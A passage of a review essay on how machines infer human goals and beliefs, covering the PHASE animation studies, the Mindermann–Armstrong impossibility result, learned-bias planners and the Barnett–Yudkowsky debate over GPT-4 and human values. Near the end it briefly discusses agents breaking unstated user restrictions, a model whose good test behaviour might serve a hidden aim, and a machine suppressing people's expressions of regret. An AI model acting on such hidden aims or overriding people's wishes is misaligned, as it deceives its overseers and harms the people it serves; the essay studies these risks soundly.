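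One reason is that the simulated pedestrians had few false beliefs, wrongly believing at most five of the 24 places were closed. The model also estimated those beliefs poorly. It was correct about 76% of the time, while assuming that people believed every place was open would have been correct about 85% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers trained the model to put extra weight on finding places believed closed. When they added more false beliefs to the simulator, the model identified them better and relied on them more.

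In a stricter test, the researchers made the same edit to the model and to the simulated pedestrian, then compared the model's new prediction with the pedestrian's new destination. The two matched between 6% and 22% of the time, depending on the kind of edit and how common false beliefs were. Random guesses would match about 4% of the time. Editing the model therefore tends to move its prediction in the right direction, but does not reliably show where the pedestrian would go.

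Using the method on real people would require a substitute for the labels. Doering and colleagues suggest inferring people's desires from the places they visit, and their beliefs from changes in their routes after a publicly announced closure. The smoker example shows why visits are imperfect evidence of desire.

### What a combination inherits

One objection is that a combined system has the weaknesses of both approaches. Its written structure can rule out the correct answer, and its learned parts can be as hard to understand as any other network. How far this is true depends on which parts the designers wrote and which they left to be learned.

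| System | What experts still fix | What learning or a language model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Feature traces (Bobu and colleagues) | A weighted sum of features | The features |
| CLIPS | The goals, the planner, and how people decide what to mention | The probability of each sentence |
| AutoToM | The kinds of mental state and how they can be connected | The possible goals and beliefs, and every probability |
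| ROTE | The rule for slips and a preference for short programs | The programs |
| Bottleneck model (Doering and colleagues) | The 24 destinations, and the links from beliefs and desires to goals | The estimates of beliefs and desires, and how they affect the prediction |

CLIPS and the bottleneck model both have the postbox problem, since neither can infer a goal that is missing from its list. Adding a 25th destination to the bottleneck model would also require changing its outputs and retraining it. A weighted sum of taught features cannot represent a reward in which features interact, like the one in Binaryworld, although Bobu and colleagues note that their features would also work with a more flexible formula.

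AutoToM avoids fixed lists by using a language model to propose goals, but nobody can check in advance which goals it will leave out. Designers can make the structure less restrictive by leaving more to the learned parts, but this makes the system harder to understand.

The belief channel also shows that giving part of a network a meaningful name does not ensure that the network uses it as intended. Still, the channel let the researchers discover this, because they could mark a destination as closed and see that the prediction hardly changed. They could not have run this test on an ordinary network, which has no belief channel.

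It is also unclear how much the written structure contributes once the language model is strong enough. *CEMIR vs. FISER* compares two ways of interpreting ambiguous household requests, tested on 400 episodes with four language models ranging from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-5. FISER has the language model infer the person's goal before choosing an action. CEMIR instead gives it extra descriptions and images of the scene, generated from the same text. The two methods did not differ significantly for any model at any of four levels of difficulty. Results depended much more on which language model was used than on the method.

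However, neither method uses a Bayesian calculation, and the study did not include a version with no added structure or information. The comparison in the building game was more relevant because two of the robots used the same language model and differed only in whether they inferred the person's goal. Repeating that comparison with many more participants and a range of language models would help show whether the benefit of written structure shrinks as the models improve.

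## Is recognising intent more like seeing or more like reasoning?

The case for learned features assumes that people recognise help or hostility much as they recognise a cup, without working anything out. People might instead reason about what each person could want, as in Bayesian inverse planning. Two studies tested these ideas on the same animations of moving shapes. The 2023 study concluded that visual information may be enough to recognise social interactions, while the 2026 study concluded that people reason about goals and physics.

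### Animations with an answer key

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people see social events, such as chasing and hiding, in films of simple moving shapes. The *PHASE* dataset (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) is a modern version of these films. It contains 500 animations of 10 to 25 seconds. Each shows two agents, which are shapes that move by themselves, in an area with walls, four coloured landmarks and up to two objects. The agents differ in size and strength, and they can see only part of the area at a time. An agent may want to reach a landmark, take an object to one, or get closer to or further from the other agent. It may also want to help or hinder the other agent.

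A program generated the animations. A planner chose each agent's actions, and a physics engine worked out the results, such as whether a weak agent could move a heavy object. The planner tried to maximise this reward:

reward = (1 − |α|) × own goal + α × other agent's goal − effort

An agent with α = 1 helps the other agent, an agent with α = −1 hinders it, and an agent with α = 0 pursues its own goal. The researchers chose the agents' goals, so the correct answers are known, unlike with real intentions. They labelled 200 of the animations friendly, 192 adversarial and 108 neutral.

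### A network and a simulator

SocialGNN judges the relationship between agents directly from their movements, without representing their goals or predicting what they will do next. It is a graph neural network, which represents a scene as points joined by lines. In each frame, the points are the agents and objects, with their positions, speeds, directions and sizes, and a line joins any two that are touching. The network also receives the positions of the walls and landmarks. It combines the frames in order and classifies the relationship as friendly, neutral or adversarial. Its designers trained it on the judgements of 241 people, using the most common answer for each animation as the label.

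Experts did contribute something to SocialGNN, however. Its designers chose the graph because they thought interactions depend on relations between things. A similar network without the graph matched people's judgements less well, even when it received a list of which things were touching.

SIMPLE, which Netanyahu and colleagues introduced along with the animations, works by inverse planning. Each of its hypotheses specifies both agents' goals, their strengths, and whether either is helping or hindering the other. The program then follows these steps:

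1. It makes 15 guesses from quick cues. For example, a goal is more likely if an agent moved towards it or ended up near it.
2. It simulates the animation that each hypothesis would produce.
3. It compares the simulated movements with the real ones.
4. For each hypothesis, it picks a stretch of about two and a half seconds, favouring those where the simulation fits badly, and makes a new guess from that stretch alone. It tends to keep the new guess if it fits better.
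5. It repeats this revision six times, then gives the most weight to the hypotheses that fit best.

The fit determines the likelihood in Bayes' rule:

P(movements | hypothesis) ∝ exp(−0.05 × total distance between real and simulated movements)

Suppose the total distance is 40 units if the red agent is helping and 100 if it is stealing. The movements are then about 20 (e³) times as probable if red is helping as if it is stealing.

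Looking at short stretches is useful because when one agent blocks another, the collision can hide where the blocked agent was going, but its earlier path may show this. In the original tests, SIMPLE identified 79.5% of goals from its first guesses, 83.5% when it revised them using whole animations, and 87% when it used short stretches. Two older kinds of neural network identified 41% and 49%. Low scores like these had made a purely visual explanation of social judgements look unlikely.

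SIMPLE combines reasoning with visual cues, which it uses to make its first guesses, and a small trained network, which estimates the agents' strengths.

### The case for seeing

In 2023 SocialGNN's designers reported a much better result for a visual model. They trained the network on 300 of 400 standard animations and tested it on the other 100, repeating this with ten different splits. SocialGNN matched the most common human answer significantly more often than SIMPLE did, and nearly as often as people agreed with one another. They then trained it on all 400 and tested it on another 100 animations with new layouts and goals. SIMPLE did better on this test but needed thousands of times more computing power.

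The designers also tested whether animations that people rated similarly produced similar responses in the models. For every pair of animations, they measured how much people's ratings differed and how much each model's output or internal activity differed, then correlated the two. They repeated this while controlling for the other model to find what each explained on its own.

| Correlation with human judgements | Standard animations | New layouts and goals |
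|---|---|---|
| SocialGNN | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| SIMPLE | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| SocialGNN, controlling for SIMPLE | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| SIMPLE, controlling for SocialGNN | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Each model therefore explained something about people's judgements that the other did not. SocialGNN's designers concluded that people probably combine visual and mental strategies, although visual processing may be enough to recognise an interaction.

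SocialGNN also worked on YouTube clips of real people, where its graph showed who was looking at whom. It detected interactions better than similar networks without a graph, but much worse than people did. SIMPLE could not be tested on these clips because nobody had a simulator for the scenes in them.

### The case for reasoning

Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, asked 200 people to watch 100 of the animations. Participants chose one of 36 goals for each agent and classified the relationship. On average, they correctly identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relationships. SIMPLE was the most accurate of the models. For all four types of relationship and three of the four types of goal, its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's.

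The exception was competing goals, where two agents want to take the same object to different places. SIMPLE identified 59% of these goals and people identified 76%. There were few animations of this type, so SIMPLE's margin of error was wide, from 41% to 77%. SIMPLE often classified one agent as trying to hinder the other, or their goals as unrelated. In one animation, the green agent steals a blue circle to take it to its own landmark, but SIMPLE gave weight to the possibility that green only wanted to keep the circle away from red's landmark.

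SocialGNN did much worse on these animations, classifying none of the relationships correctly. Many of the animations show a tug-of-war, in which both agents hold the same object and pull in different directions. The agents and the object move together, much as they would if the agents were carrying it as a team, and SocialGNN often classified the agents' goals as collaborative. Simulation can be used to distinguish the two situations, because agents with the same destination would not make such jerky, conflicting movements.

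Ying and colleagues also tested a version of inverse planning without physics, which received only simple facts such as "red is touching the circle". When the agents had unrelated goals, it could recognise that their relationship was neutral, but it identified only 35% of the goals. SIMPLE's success therefore depends on modelling what agents can physically do as well as what they might want.

The only language model in the study was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can take video as input. It received a description of the scene and the full list of goals, but it did worse than SIMPLE, especially on competing goals. Google has since released stronger models, so this result is weak evidence of what current ones can do. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) tests newer models on a different set of animations, in which one triangle might coax or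 mock another. It shows the models each animation as a single image made up of still frames, so it does not test how well they follow continuous movement or the physics in PHASE.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies used the same dataset, but they did not set the models the same task.

| | 2023 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Labels used to train SocialGNN | People's most common answers | The settings that produced the animations |
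| Correct answer | People's most common answer | The settings that produced the animations |
| Test animations | 100 like those in training, then 100 with new layouts and goals | 100, most with new layouts |
| Task | Relationship, with 3 options | Relationship, and each agent's goal, with 36 options |

People sometimes disagree with the settings used to generate the animations. They often described animations with neutral settings as friendly or adversarial. For example, two agents that separately want the same ball in the same place can look like a team. In 2023 SocialGNN could learn such tendencies from its training labels, whereas SIMPLE had no human judgements to learn from. In 2026 SIMPLE had the advantage, because the correct answers were the settings it tries to recover. Ying and colleagues also compared the models with people's judgements, but they had not trained SocialGNN on human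 judgements.

SocialGNN's win in 2023 was on animations similar to those it had trained on. The 2026 study tested the models only on the dataset's 100 test animations, which appear to be the same ones on which SIMPLE did better in 2023. The studies agree in that respect. SocialGNN is good at familiar kinds of scene, but SIMPLE does better on new ones.

SocialGNN was built to recognise relationships, so Ying and colleagues added the landmarks to its graph and gave it a second output to make it identify goals as well. The training set has 320 animations with two agents each, giving 640 examples of goals, or about 18 for each of the 36 options. SocialGNN's weakness on goals could therefore come partly from a lack of examples. Researchers could test this by using the same program to generate many more animations.

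SIMPLE's biggest advantage is that it uses the same planner and physics engine that made the animations. When it tests the right hypothesis, its simulation follows the same rules as the agents on the screen. The written model in Doering and colleagues' pedestrian study had a similar advantage. Sharing the planner and physics engine also helps SIMPLE predict movement. In the 2021 tests, the models took five seconds of an animation as input and predicted the next five. SIMPLE's average error was 3.8 units, compared with about 7 for two neural networks.

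Netanyahu and colleagues argue in partial defence that the simulated agents behave much as people would. They had people control the agents with a keyboard in 100 matching scenes, then asked viewers how likely humans were to behave that way. The average rating was 4.06 out of 5 for the human-controlled agents and 3.98 for the simulated ones. However, similar ratings do not show that the movements match closely enough for SIMPLE, which compares them in detail. It would be fairer to test SIMPLE on the human-controlled animations, or with a slightly inaccurate physics engine. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that the brain's physical simulations are probably rough and noisy.

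### How much like people is SIMPLE?

SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, while the other models' correlations were below 0.6. These figures may overstate how closely SIMPLE resembles human thinking. The correlation for goals covers 7,200 numbers, one for each of 36 possible goals for each of 200 agents, and most of those goals are plainly wrong. Any model that is usually right will agree with people who are usually right. Shared mistakes would be better evidence of a shared method, but on competing goals SIMPLE made errors that most people did not.

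It is also unclear how accurate people are. In the 2021 tests, their most common answer was right for 97% of goals, compared with 87% for SIMPLE. The 78% in the 2026 study is the average for individuals, which includes mistakes that taking the most common answer removes. SIMPLE therefore does about as well as a typical viewer on most types of scene, but the earlier tests suggest it does worse than a group's most common answer.

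### How little a visual model needs

Results from a simpler network may help explain why SocialGNN does well on relationships but fails on tugs-of-war. In *Relational Information Predicts Human Behavior and Neural Responses to Complex Social Scenes*, Qin, Malik and Isik (2025) trained a network whose only input for each frame of a PHASE animation was 12 yes-or-no values showing which things were touching. It received no positions, speeds or sizes. It predicted people's judgements of relationships about as well as SocialGNN and SIMPLE did, and within the range of agreement among people, around 84%.

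This supports the idea that simple visual cues can be enough to recognise a relationship. But it also means a model can do well on this test without representing anything the agents want. Contact alone does not distinguish a tug-of-war from carrying an object together, because both agents touch the object in each case.

Similar cues matter in films of real people. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (Qin and Isik, 2025) used 250 three-second videos of pairs of people in everyday situations, and described each person with six numbers giving the head's position and the direction it faced in three dimensions. These 12 numbers per video predicted people's ratings of the interactions about as well as, or better than, the features learned by many vision networks. Adding them to 351 existing networks improved 349 at predicting whether viewers would say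 the two people were facing each other, and 322 at predicting whether viewers would say they were communicating.

This complicates the comparison with vision, where learned features have replaced designed ones, because features chosen by experts added information that most learned features lacked. But other neural networks had extracted the head positions from the videos, and the vision networks had not been trained specifically to judge social interactions. Qin and Isik say that recognising motives and intentions probably requires more than such simple cues.

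### Both kinds of processing in the brain

Brain imaging is another way to compare the models with people. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, scanned people while they watched 50 of the PHASE animations, and analysed the results from 25 of them. The researchers focused on two regions. The posterior superior temporal sulcus (pSTS) responds when people watch others interact, and the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) responds when they think about others' beliefs. Before analysing the data, the researchers predicted that SocialGNN would best match activity in the pSTS and SIMPLE would best match activity in the TPJ.

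The prediction was wrong. On the right side of the brain, both models matched activity in both regions, with no significant difference between the models, and each explained some activity that the other did not. A similar network without SocialGNN's graph matched activity in neither region. The researchers had chosen animations on which the two models gave rather different results (the correlation was 0.27) while each still agreed with people's ratings. This made the models easier to tell apart, but it also made each more likely to explain activity that the other did not. Their separate contributions might be smaller for a random selection of animations.

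*Investigating the neural computations underlying visual social inference* (Malik, Shu and colleagues, 2024) had suggested a clearer division, with SocialGNN better fitting regions towards the back of the brain and SIMPLE better fitting some regions further forward. The 2026 study could not properly test the finding about SIMPLE in its analysis of individual regions, because the signals from the regions further forward were too unreliable.

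The two models did differ in when they matched brain activity. The researchers divided each ten-second animation into two-second windows. SocialGNN's match rose in the early and middle parts of the animation and then fell, while SIMPLE's grew gradually. This difference was clear in the pSTS but fell just short of significance in the TPJ. The pattern fits the idea that people form a quick visual impression and then work out what the agents want. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and these brain scans are too slow to show whether the two regions were exchanging information. The participants also judged only relationships, so the study does not show how the brain identifies goals.

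### Combining quick impressions with simulation

The evidence that recognising intent is like seeing is strongest for broad questions about familiar scenes, such as whether two people are getting on. It is weaker for working out what each of them wants, especially in a new setting, where simulation has done better. But the simulator in those tests was exactly right, so a designer without an accurate simulator of a kitchen or a street cannot assume that SIMPLE's results would carry over.

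Malik and colleagues suggest building models that do both, with a quick visual judgement narrowing down the hypotheses for a slower simulation. SIMPLE already does this in a basic way by making its first guesses from visual cues. The simulation's results could then feed back into the visual part.

Ying and colleagues propose another combination, in which researchers would run SIMPLE's slow simulations on many animations in advance and train a network to give the same probabilities in a single pass. This technique, called amortised inference, would move most of the computation from the moment of use to training. It could also explain how people recognise intent so quickly in familiar situations, even if that ability depends on earlier reasoning. Researchers would still need to test the network on new layouts and tugs-of-war, because it might reproduce SIMPLE's answers on the training animations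 without learning the physics behind them.

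## Can intent be learned from behaviour without assumptions about people?

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system cannot work out both what people want and where they go wrong from their behaviour alone, however long it watches them. Learning both this way would have been convenient, because nobody can list every human bias. Nearly every system described so far had help beyond recorded behaviour. Experts wrote a formula for human error, viewers labelled animations, or researchers told participants what to aim for.

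### Three explanations of one walk

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person with two functions. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes every bias and blind spot. Together they produce a policy, which is a rule for what the person does in every situation. To give the observer the best possible chance, the proof assumes the observer already knows the whole policy and only has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

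Take the walker who turns left and goes to the café. Suppose R gives the café a value of +1 and the library a value of −1, and −R swaps the two. At least three explanations fit:

1. The walker wants the café and always chooses the best action for getting there, so they maximise R.
2. The walker wants the library and always chooses the worst action for getting there, so they minimise −R.
3. The walker goes left out of habit and would do so whatever they wanted, so R could be anything.

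The habit explanation is enough to prove the theorem. For any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. Paired with this planner, every reward function fits the behaviour perfectly.

The perverse walker who minimises −R is also a problem for the Boltzmann formula. In the earlier example, with β = 1, a walker who wants the café steps left with probability 0.88. If β is −1 and all the values change sign, the two minus signs cancel and the probability is still 0.88. Users of the formula must therefore assume that β is positive to infer that the walker wants the café.

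Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Doubling every reward doesn't change what a person should do, so that ambiguity is harmless. Others disappear when the observer sees the person in more situations. For example, someone may turn left only because roadworks block the right-hand route, and an observer could learn this by watching them on a day without roadworks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if actions have sufficiently different effects across the observed environments, an inferred reward will carry over to new environments, even when other rewards also fit the behaviour.

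Variety does not rule out the perverse walker, though. Write −p for the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

This is true on every map, so the perverse walker and the ordinary one behave identically everywhere.

A machine that acts on its guess could do a lot of harm. Suppose it can take the walker to the café, to the library or to any point between them. Taking the walker to the wrong place is the worst possible mistake, and stopping halfway is half as bad whichever place the walker wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of the same work, prove that no strategy can guarantee a better result, because whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst mistake available.

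### Why simplicity does not help

Impossibility results like this are common in machine learning, and researchers usually get round them by preferring simpler explanations. The perverse walker and the walker with no reason for turning left both seem contrived, so one might expect this preference to rule them out.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the explanation that a person acts purely from habit and wants nothing. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person does is a million lines long. No explanation of the person can be much shorter, because every explanation has to reproduce the same behaviour. The habit explanation consists of those million lines plus a line or two that sets every reward to zero, so it is about as short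 as an explanation can be.

Another explanation of nearly the same length assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else, and adds a planner that always chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. Under this explanation nobody makes mistakes, so the smoker described by Evans and colleagues wants to smoke, and the student described by Shah and colleagues wanted to miss the deadline.

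A sensible explanation, which separates what people want from the mistakes they make, could at best be as short as these. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is longer, because it has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include that difference. It would also have to specify whose idea of a mistake it uses, since Americans and Indians in another study explained the same behaviour differently. The problem of the perverse walker does not depend on this conjecture, because reversing a sensible explanation adds only two minus signs.

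The measure does depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but they would have to know the explanation first.

People infer intent all the time and often agree about it, so Mindermann and Armstrong do not conclude that the task is hopeless. Their theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a mistake and which desires are plausible. One example is that people usually act in ways that help them get what they want. Few people would dispute this assumption, which rules out the perverse walker, but it cannot come from the recorded behaviour.

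### The limits of perfect prediction

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had made a related argument in 2015. In his "easy goal inference problem", an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences, and must find any reasonable description of roughly what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open.

A machine with such a table could imitate the person exactly, which may be enough for a self-driving car. But people also want help to do better than they would alone. A perfect predictor would predict that the student will start the paper a month early and still miss the deadline. An assistant can help only if it treats the missed deadline as a mistake, and the table does not record which actions are mistakes. Improving on human performance therefore depends on an error model, which specifies which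 parts of someone's behaviour are mistakes and so determines what the assistant should do differently. In most IRL systems, this model is little more than random noise.

Researchers also cannot choose an error model by checking which one predicts best, since the three explanations of the walk all predict the same steps. Christiano doubted that writing down how people fall short of their aims would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

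Two proposals could let a helper infer intent without a catalogue of human biases, but both still rely on assumptions about people. The first assumes that people get easy decisions right and fail at hard ones because they lack time or ability. A wrong answer in a difficult exam then reveals little about what someone wants, while stepping out of the way of a bus reveals a lot. The second lets people deliberate for longer with better information, and treats what they then choose as what they really want. This assumes that more thinking brings people closer to their real aims rather than leading them to abandon those aims.

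### Learning the biases along with the goals

Shah and colleagues tested whether weak assumptions like these were enough for a system to learn people's biases from data. They simulated the demonstrators, so they knew the true reward functions. Each demonstrator moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, and its moves sometimes slipped sideways.

One demonstrator planned perfectly and five were biased. Two of the biased ones were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated, like those of Evans and colleagues. Another looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would work, and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, making 12 in all.

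A neural network played the part of the planner. Its layers imitate a standard planning calculation, in which the value of each square depends on the values of its neighbours. Because every step of the network is adjustable, the same training method can change either the planner or the rewards until the two together reproduce the behaviour. The researchers used 8,000 demonstrations, each showing what the demonstrator would do everywhere on one grid, and compared two ways of avoiding the impossibility result:

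- **Some rewards known.** The network learned how the demonstrator plans from 7,000 grids whose rewards it was given. It then inferred the rewards on the other 1,000.
- **No rewards known.** The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner on simulated data. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator, on the assumption that the demonstrator was close to rational.

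Both methods assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate either a perfect planner or a Boltzmann one and did not let it adapt. They also tried an exact planning calculation in place of the network. Each method's score is the share of the best possible reward that a perfect planner would earn using the inferred rewards. The first two columns below average the paper's results for the six demonstrators of each type.

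| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, no rewards known | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann behaviour | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Exact planner | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

The assumption of near-rationality was essential. When the researchers skipped the initial training on a perfect planner and fitted the planner and rewards together from scratch, the score fell to 2.6%, about what random rewards would give.

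That version was also the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls and had each system predict the demonstrator's next move, it was the most accurate for all 12 demonstrators. When the demonstrator was the perfect planner, the version trained from scratch was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started out rational. The exact planner was right only 26% of the time, yet it earned 98.1% of the possible reward for this demonstrator. Accuracy is limited for every system because several moves are often equally good, but the ranking is almost the reverse of the ranking for inferring intent. Christiano described this situation, in which the system that best fits the behaviour is the worst at identifying its purpose.

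### Random errors mattered more than biases

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning a demonstrator's biases helps, but that replacing an exact planner with a neural network hurts far more than this helps. They base this on the perfect demonstrator, for which the exact planner scored 98.1% and the two learned planners scored 86.9% and 88.5%.

The full results do not support such a strong statement. The exact planner also did well on the biased demonstrators, as long as they were not noisy. With noise, it often did very badly, scoring 8.7% on the demonstrator whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise. Over all 12 demonstrators, both learned planners comfortably beat the exact planner. Using a network lost about 10 or 11 percentage points, while learning gained 7 to 10 points over assuming Boltzmann behaviour and about 20 over assuming perfection. The paper does not include an exact planner built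 for noisy behaviour, which would have been a stronger competitor.

But the results are less encouraging for learning than the averages suggest. For demonstrators without noise, the network that assumed perfect planning did about as well as the learned planners, even when the demonstrators were biased. For noisy demonstrators, the network that assumed Boltzmann behaviour nearly matched the learned planner that had no known rewards. That planner's advantage therefore came mainly from adapting to whether a demonstrator was noisy. Only the method with some known rewards clearly gained from learning a bias. It scored over 98% on the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, compared with about 75% for the network that assumed Boltzmann behaviour.

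The scoring may explain why biases mattered so little. In a 2020 podcast interview with Filan, Shah said the score depended mostly on identifying the single most valuable square. A biased demonstrator that eventually reaches that square reveals its location, even to a system that misunderstands the route. The error model would matter more in a test where people, like the smoker, often fail to reach what they want.

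Shah also partly defended the Boltzmann formula. A usable model has to give every action some probability and better actions a higher probability. The formula does both, although using it still leads to misreadings of systematic mistakes.

It is hard to know a person's reward outside a simulation, but Filan mentioned a method from economics in which researchers pay participants in lottery tickets. Two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning that one does, so anyone who simply wants to win should value them twice as much. Researchers therefore know the reward without asking, and could study how people plan in such tasks and apply the result elsewhere. However, Shah and colleagues warn that people may have different biases in different tasks, so how someone acts when paid in lottery tickets may reveal little about how they write papers.

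The neural network in these experiments was small and used a 2016 design, so a better one would reduce the loss from approximate planning, but it would not remove the need for an assumption about rationality. Later theorists have mostly started from such an assumption and worked out its consequences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, shows which reward functions remain possible under each of the common behaviour models.

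### Listening to what people say

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a spelling bee contestant who gets a letter wrong, curses, calls themselves an idiot and looks at the floor. Anyone watching knows that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. The theorem still applies, because the curse is also behaviour, and a perverse contestant might curse on succeeding. But if a system assumes that expressions of regret are evidence about what people want, it can learn from millions of them. Simplicity then becomes useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that most expressions of shame mean similar things than that each has its own meaning.

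Armstrong and Mindermann warn against turning this assumption into a goal. A machine that tried to minimise expressions of regret might stop people from expressing it.

Language also contains evidence about wishes that people seldom act on. The smoker's behaviour may show no wish to quit, but the smoker can mention one. A language model learns from many such remarks, and from people's opinions about who was being foolish, weak-willed or unlucky. It can therefore learn the normative assumptions that people share, as facts about how people describe one another. Asked why the student missed the deadline, the model will probably mention the planning fallacy rather than a preference for missing deadlines. Developers who treat these descriptions as correct are still making an assumption, but they no longer have to write the descriptions themselves.

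### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had made much of an old problem look easier. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had long stressed that human values are complicated. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. The wish leaves out almost everything the person cares about, so the genie grants it by blowing up the building, which moves her out.

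Barnett distinguished three things a machine might have:

- an understanding of human values somewhere inside it
- an explicit function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is
- a motivation to bring good outcomes about

Barnett's claim was about the function that judges outcomes. People can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a judgement close to an ordinary person's, and it usually does what they meant when they give it instructions. Barnett thought that models would soon do this about as reliably as people, so MIRI should become more optimistic about at least this part of the problem. He did not claim that GPT-4 was motivated to act on what people want, and he said MIRI had never doubted that an advanced machine would understand it.

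Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the original argument. In his view, predicting what people will approve of was always going to be the easy part for a sufficiently capable machine. The hard part is making the machine itself prefer a particular set of values, and complicated values make that harder because they are a smaller target. His genie story was meant to show how much a wish has to contain, not that machines would fail to understand wishes.

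*The Value Learning Problem* gives some support to both Barnett and Yudkowsky. In it, Soares says that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, but that the formal specification could match people's intentions poorly. That is partly a worry about specification, as Barnett said. But Soares begins by saying that such a machine would not automatically act as intended, which is closer to Yudkowsky's account.

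Soares replied to Barnett that the difficulty was in finding a concept that would still give good results when a very powerful machine pursued it as far as possible. He did not think it was hard to know that someone should call an ambulance for a woman in labour whose car has a flat tyre. But if such a machine maximised whatever GPT-4 calls moral, he expected the result to be bad, because small errors that hardly matter in conversation would matter enormously. He added that most people could not state such a concept directly either, because what they value depends on how they would reflect and resolve conflicts between their desires. He therefore preferred to have a machine defer to that process. He also considered choosing the right values to be less than a fifth of the overall problem, most of which was getting a machine to pursue any chosen aim at all.

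Another critic pointed out that a program could also telephone a stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody would call this a solution. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger would be slow and would not know the situation, whereas a machine could consult a built-in language model at every step. Faster and better-informed judgements are more useful, but they do not address Soares's worry about what happens when a machine searches for outcomes that the judge will rate highly.

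People also disagree about whether knowing about values makes a machine more likely to adopt them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that training tends to correct false beliefs because they make a machine fail at many tasks, while a machine with the wrong values can predict the weather or the economy just as well as one with the right values. Others replied that developers decide what to reward and can correct bad conduct as directly as bad predictions. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that a model can know what honesty means without caring about it, but that current models have to learn such concepts early, which makes the concepts more likely to shape their motives.

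*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* questions whether prediction can identify people's values. Values belong to a description of people that is more abstract than biology but less abstract than population statistics, and a system scored only on prediction will tend towards lower-level detail. It also questions whether adding a channel of text from people would fix this. Kwon's probes are partial evidence to the contrary, since they also worked on models trained only to predict text. But Kwon needed labelled messages to train the probes, so a person still had to decide what to look for.

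### Saying, reflecting and acting

The participants often seem to disagree more than they do, because "knowing human values" can mean knowing what people say they want or what they would want after careful thought. Knowing either is also different from acting on it.

Barnett's argument is strongest when applied to what people say they want. Models released since GPT-4 have added to the evidence for it, for example by guessing what the reliable speaker meant in Bila and colleagues' building game. For an assistant that interprets everyday requests, a language model now supplies much of what experts once had to write.

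We can learn little from the evidence about what people would want on reflection, because there are no known correct answers to test a model against. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which the order of questions changed what people said about their own values. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Even if a model predicted both sets of answers perfectly, we wouldn't know which set to act on. A newer model might help someone think the matter through, but judging whether it had helped would require a view about what good reflection is.

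Tests of later models give mixed evidence on whether they act on what they know. Some models in Kwon's study often ignored a wish for recognition that the probe could detect, and the agents in Huang and colleagues' tests broke restrictions that users had not stated. These look more like failures to use or find information than signs of different values.

Good behaviour would not settle Yudkowsky's question about preferences either. A model that behaves well in every test might care about people's wishes, or it might have another aim that good behaviour happens to serve. Choosing between these explanations from behaviour alone requires assumptions about the model, as it does with the walker. Researchers have one advantage with a model because they can change its internal activity and see what happens, as Kwon did.

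## Do learned models predict human choices better than expert theories?

Recorded choices can show which model of behaviour predicts people best, although they cannot on their own reveal what someone wants. Psychologists have run the largest direct comparisons between expert-written theories and neural networks trained on thousands or millions of choices. The networks usually predict better when they have plenty of data and the test resembles their training. Results are mixed on new kinds of task.

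### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Suppose someone can have $40 for certain, or toss a coin for $100 or nothing. The coin toss is worth $50 on average, but many people take the $40. Expected utility theory explains this by replacing each payoff with its subjective value, or utility, which grows more slowly than the money does. If utility is the square root of the payoff, for example, the coin toss is worth 5 and the $40 is worth 6.3. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, replaces the probabilities as well:

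value of a gamble = sum over its outcomes of u(payoff) × w(probability)

The curve u usually gives losses more weight than equal gains, and the curve w gives unlikely outcomes more weight than their probability justifies.

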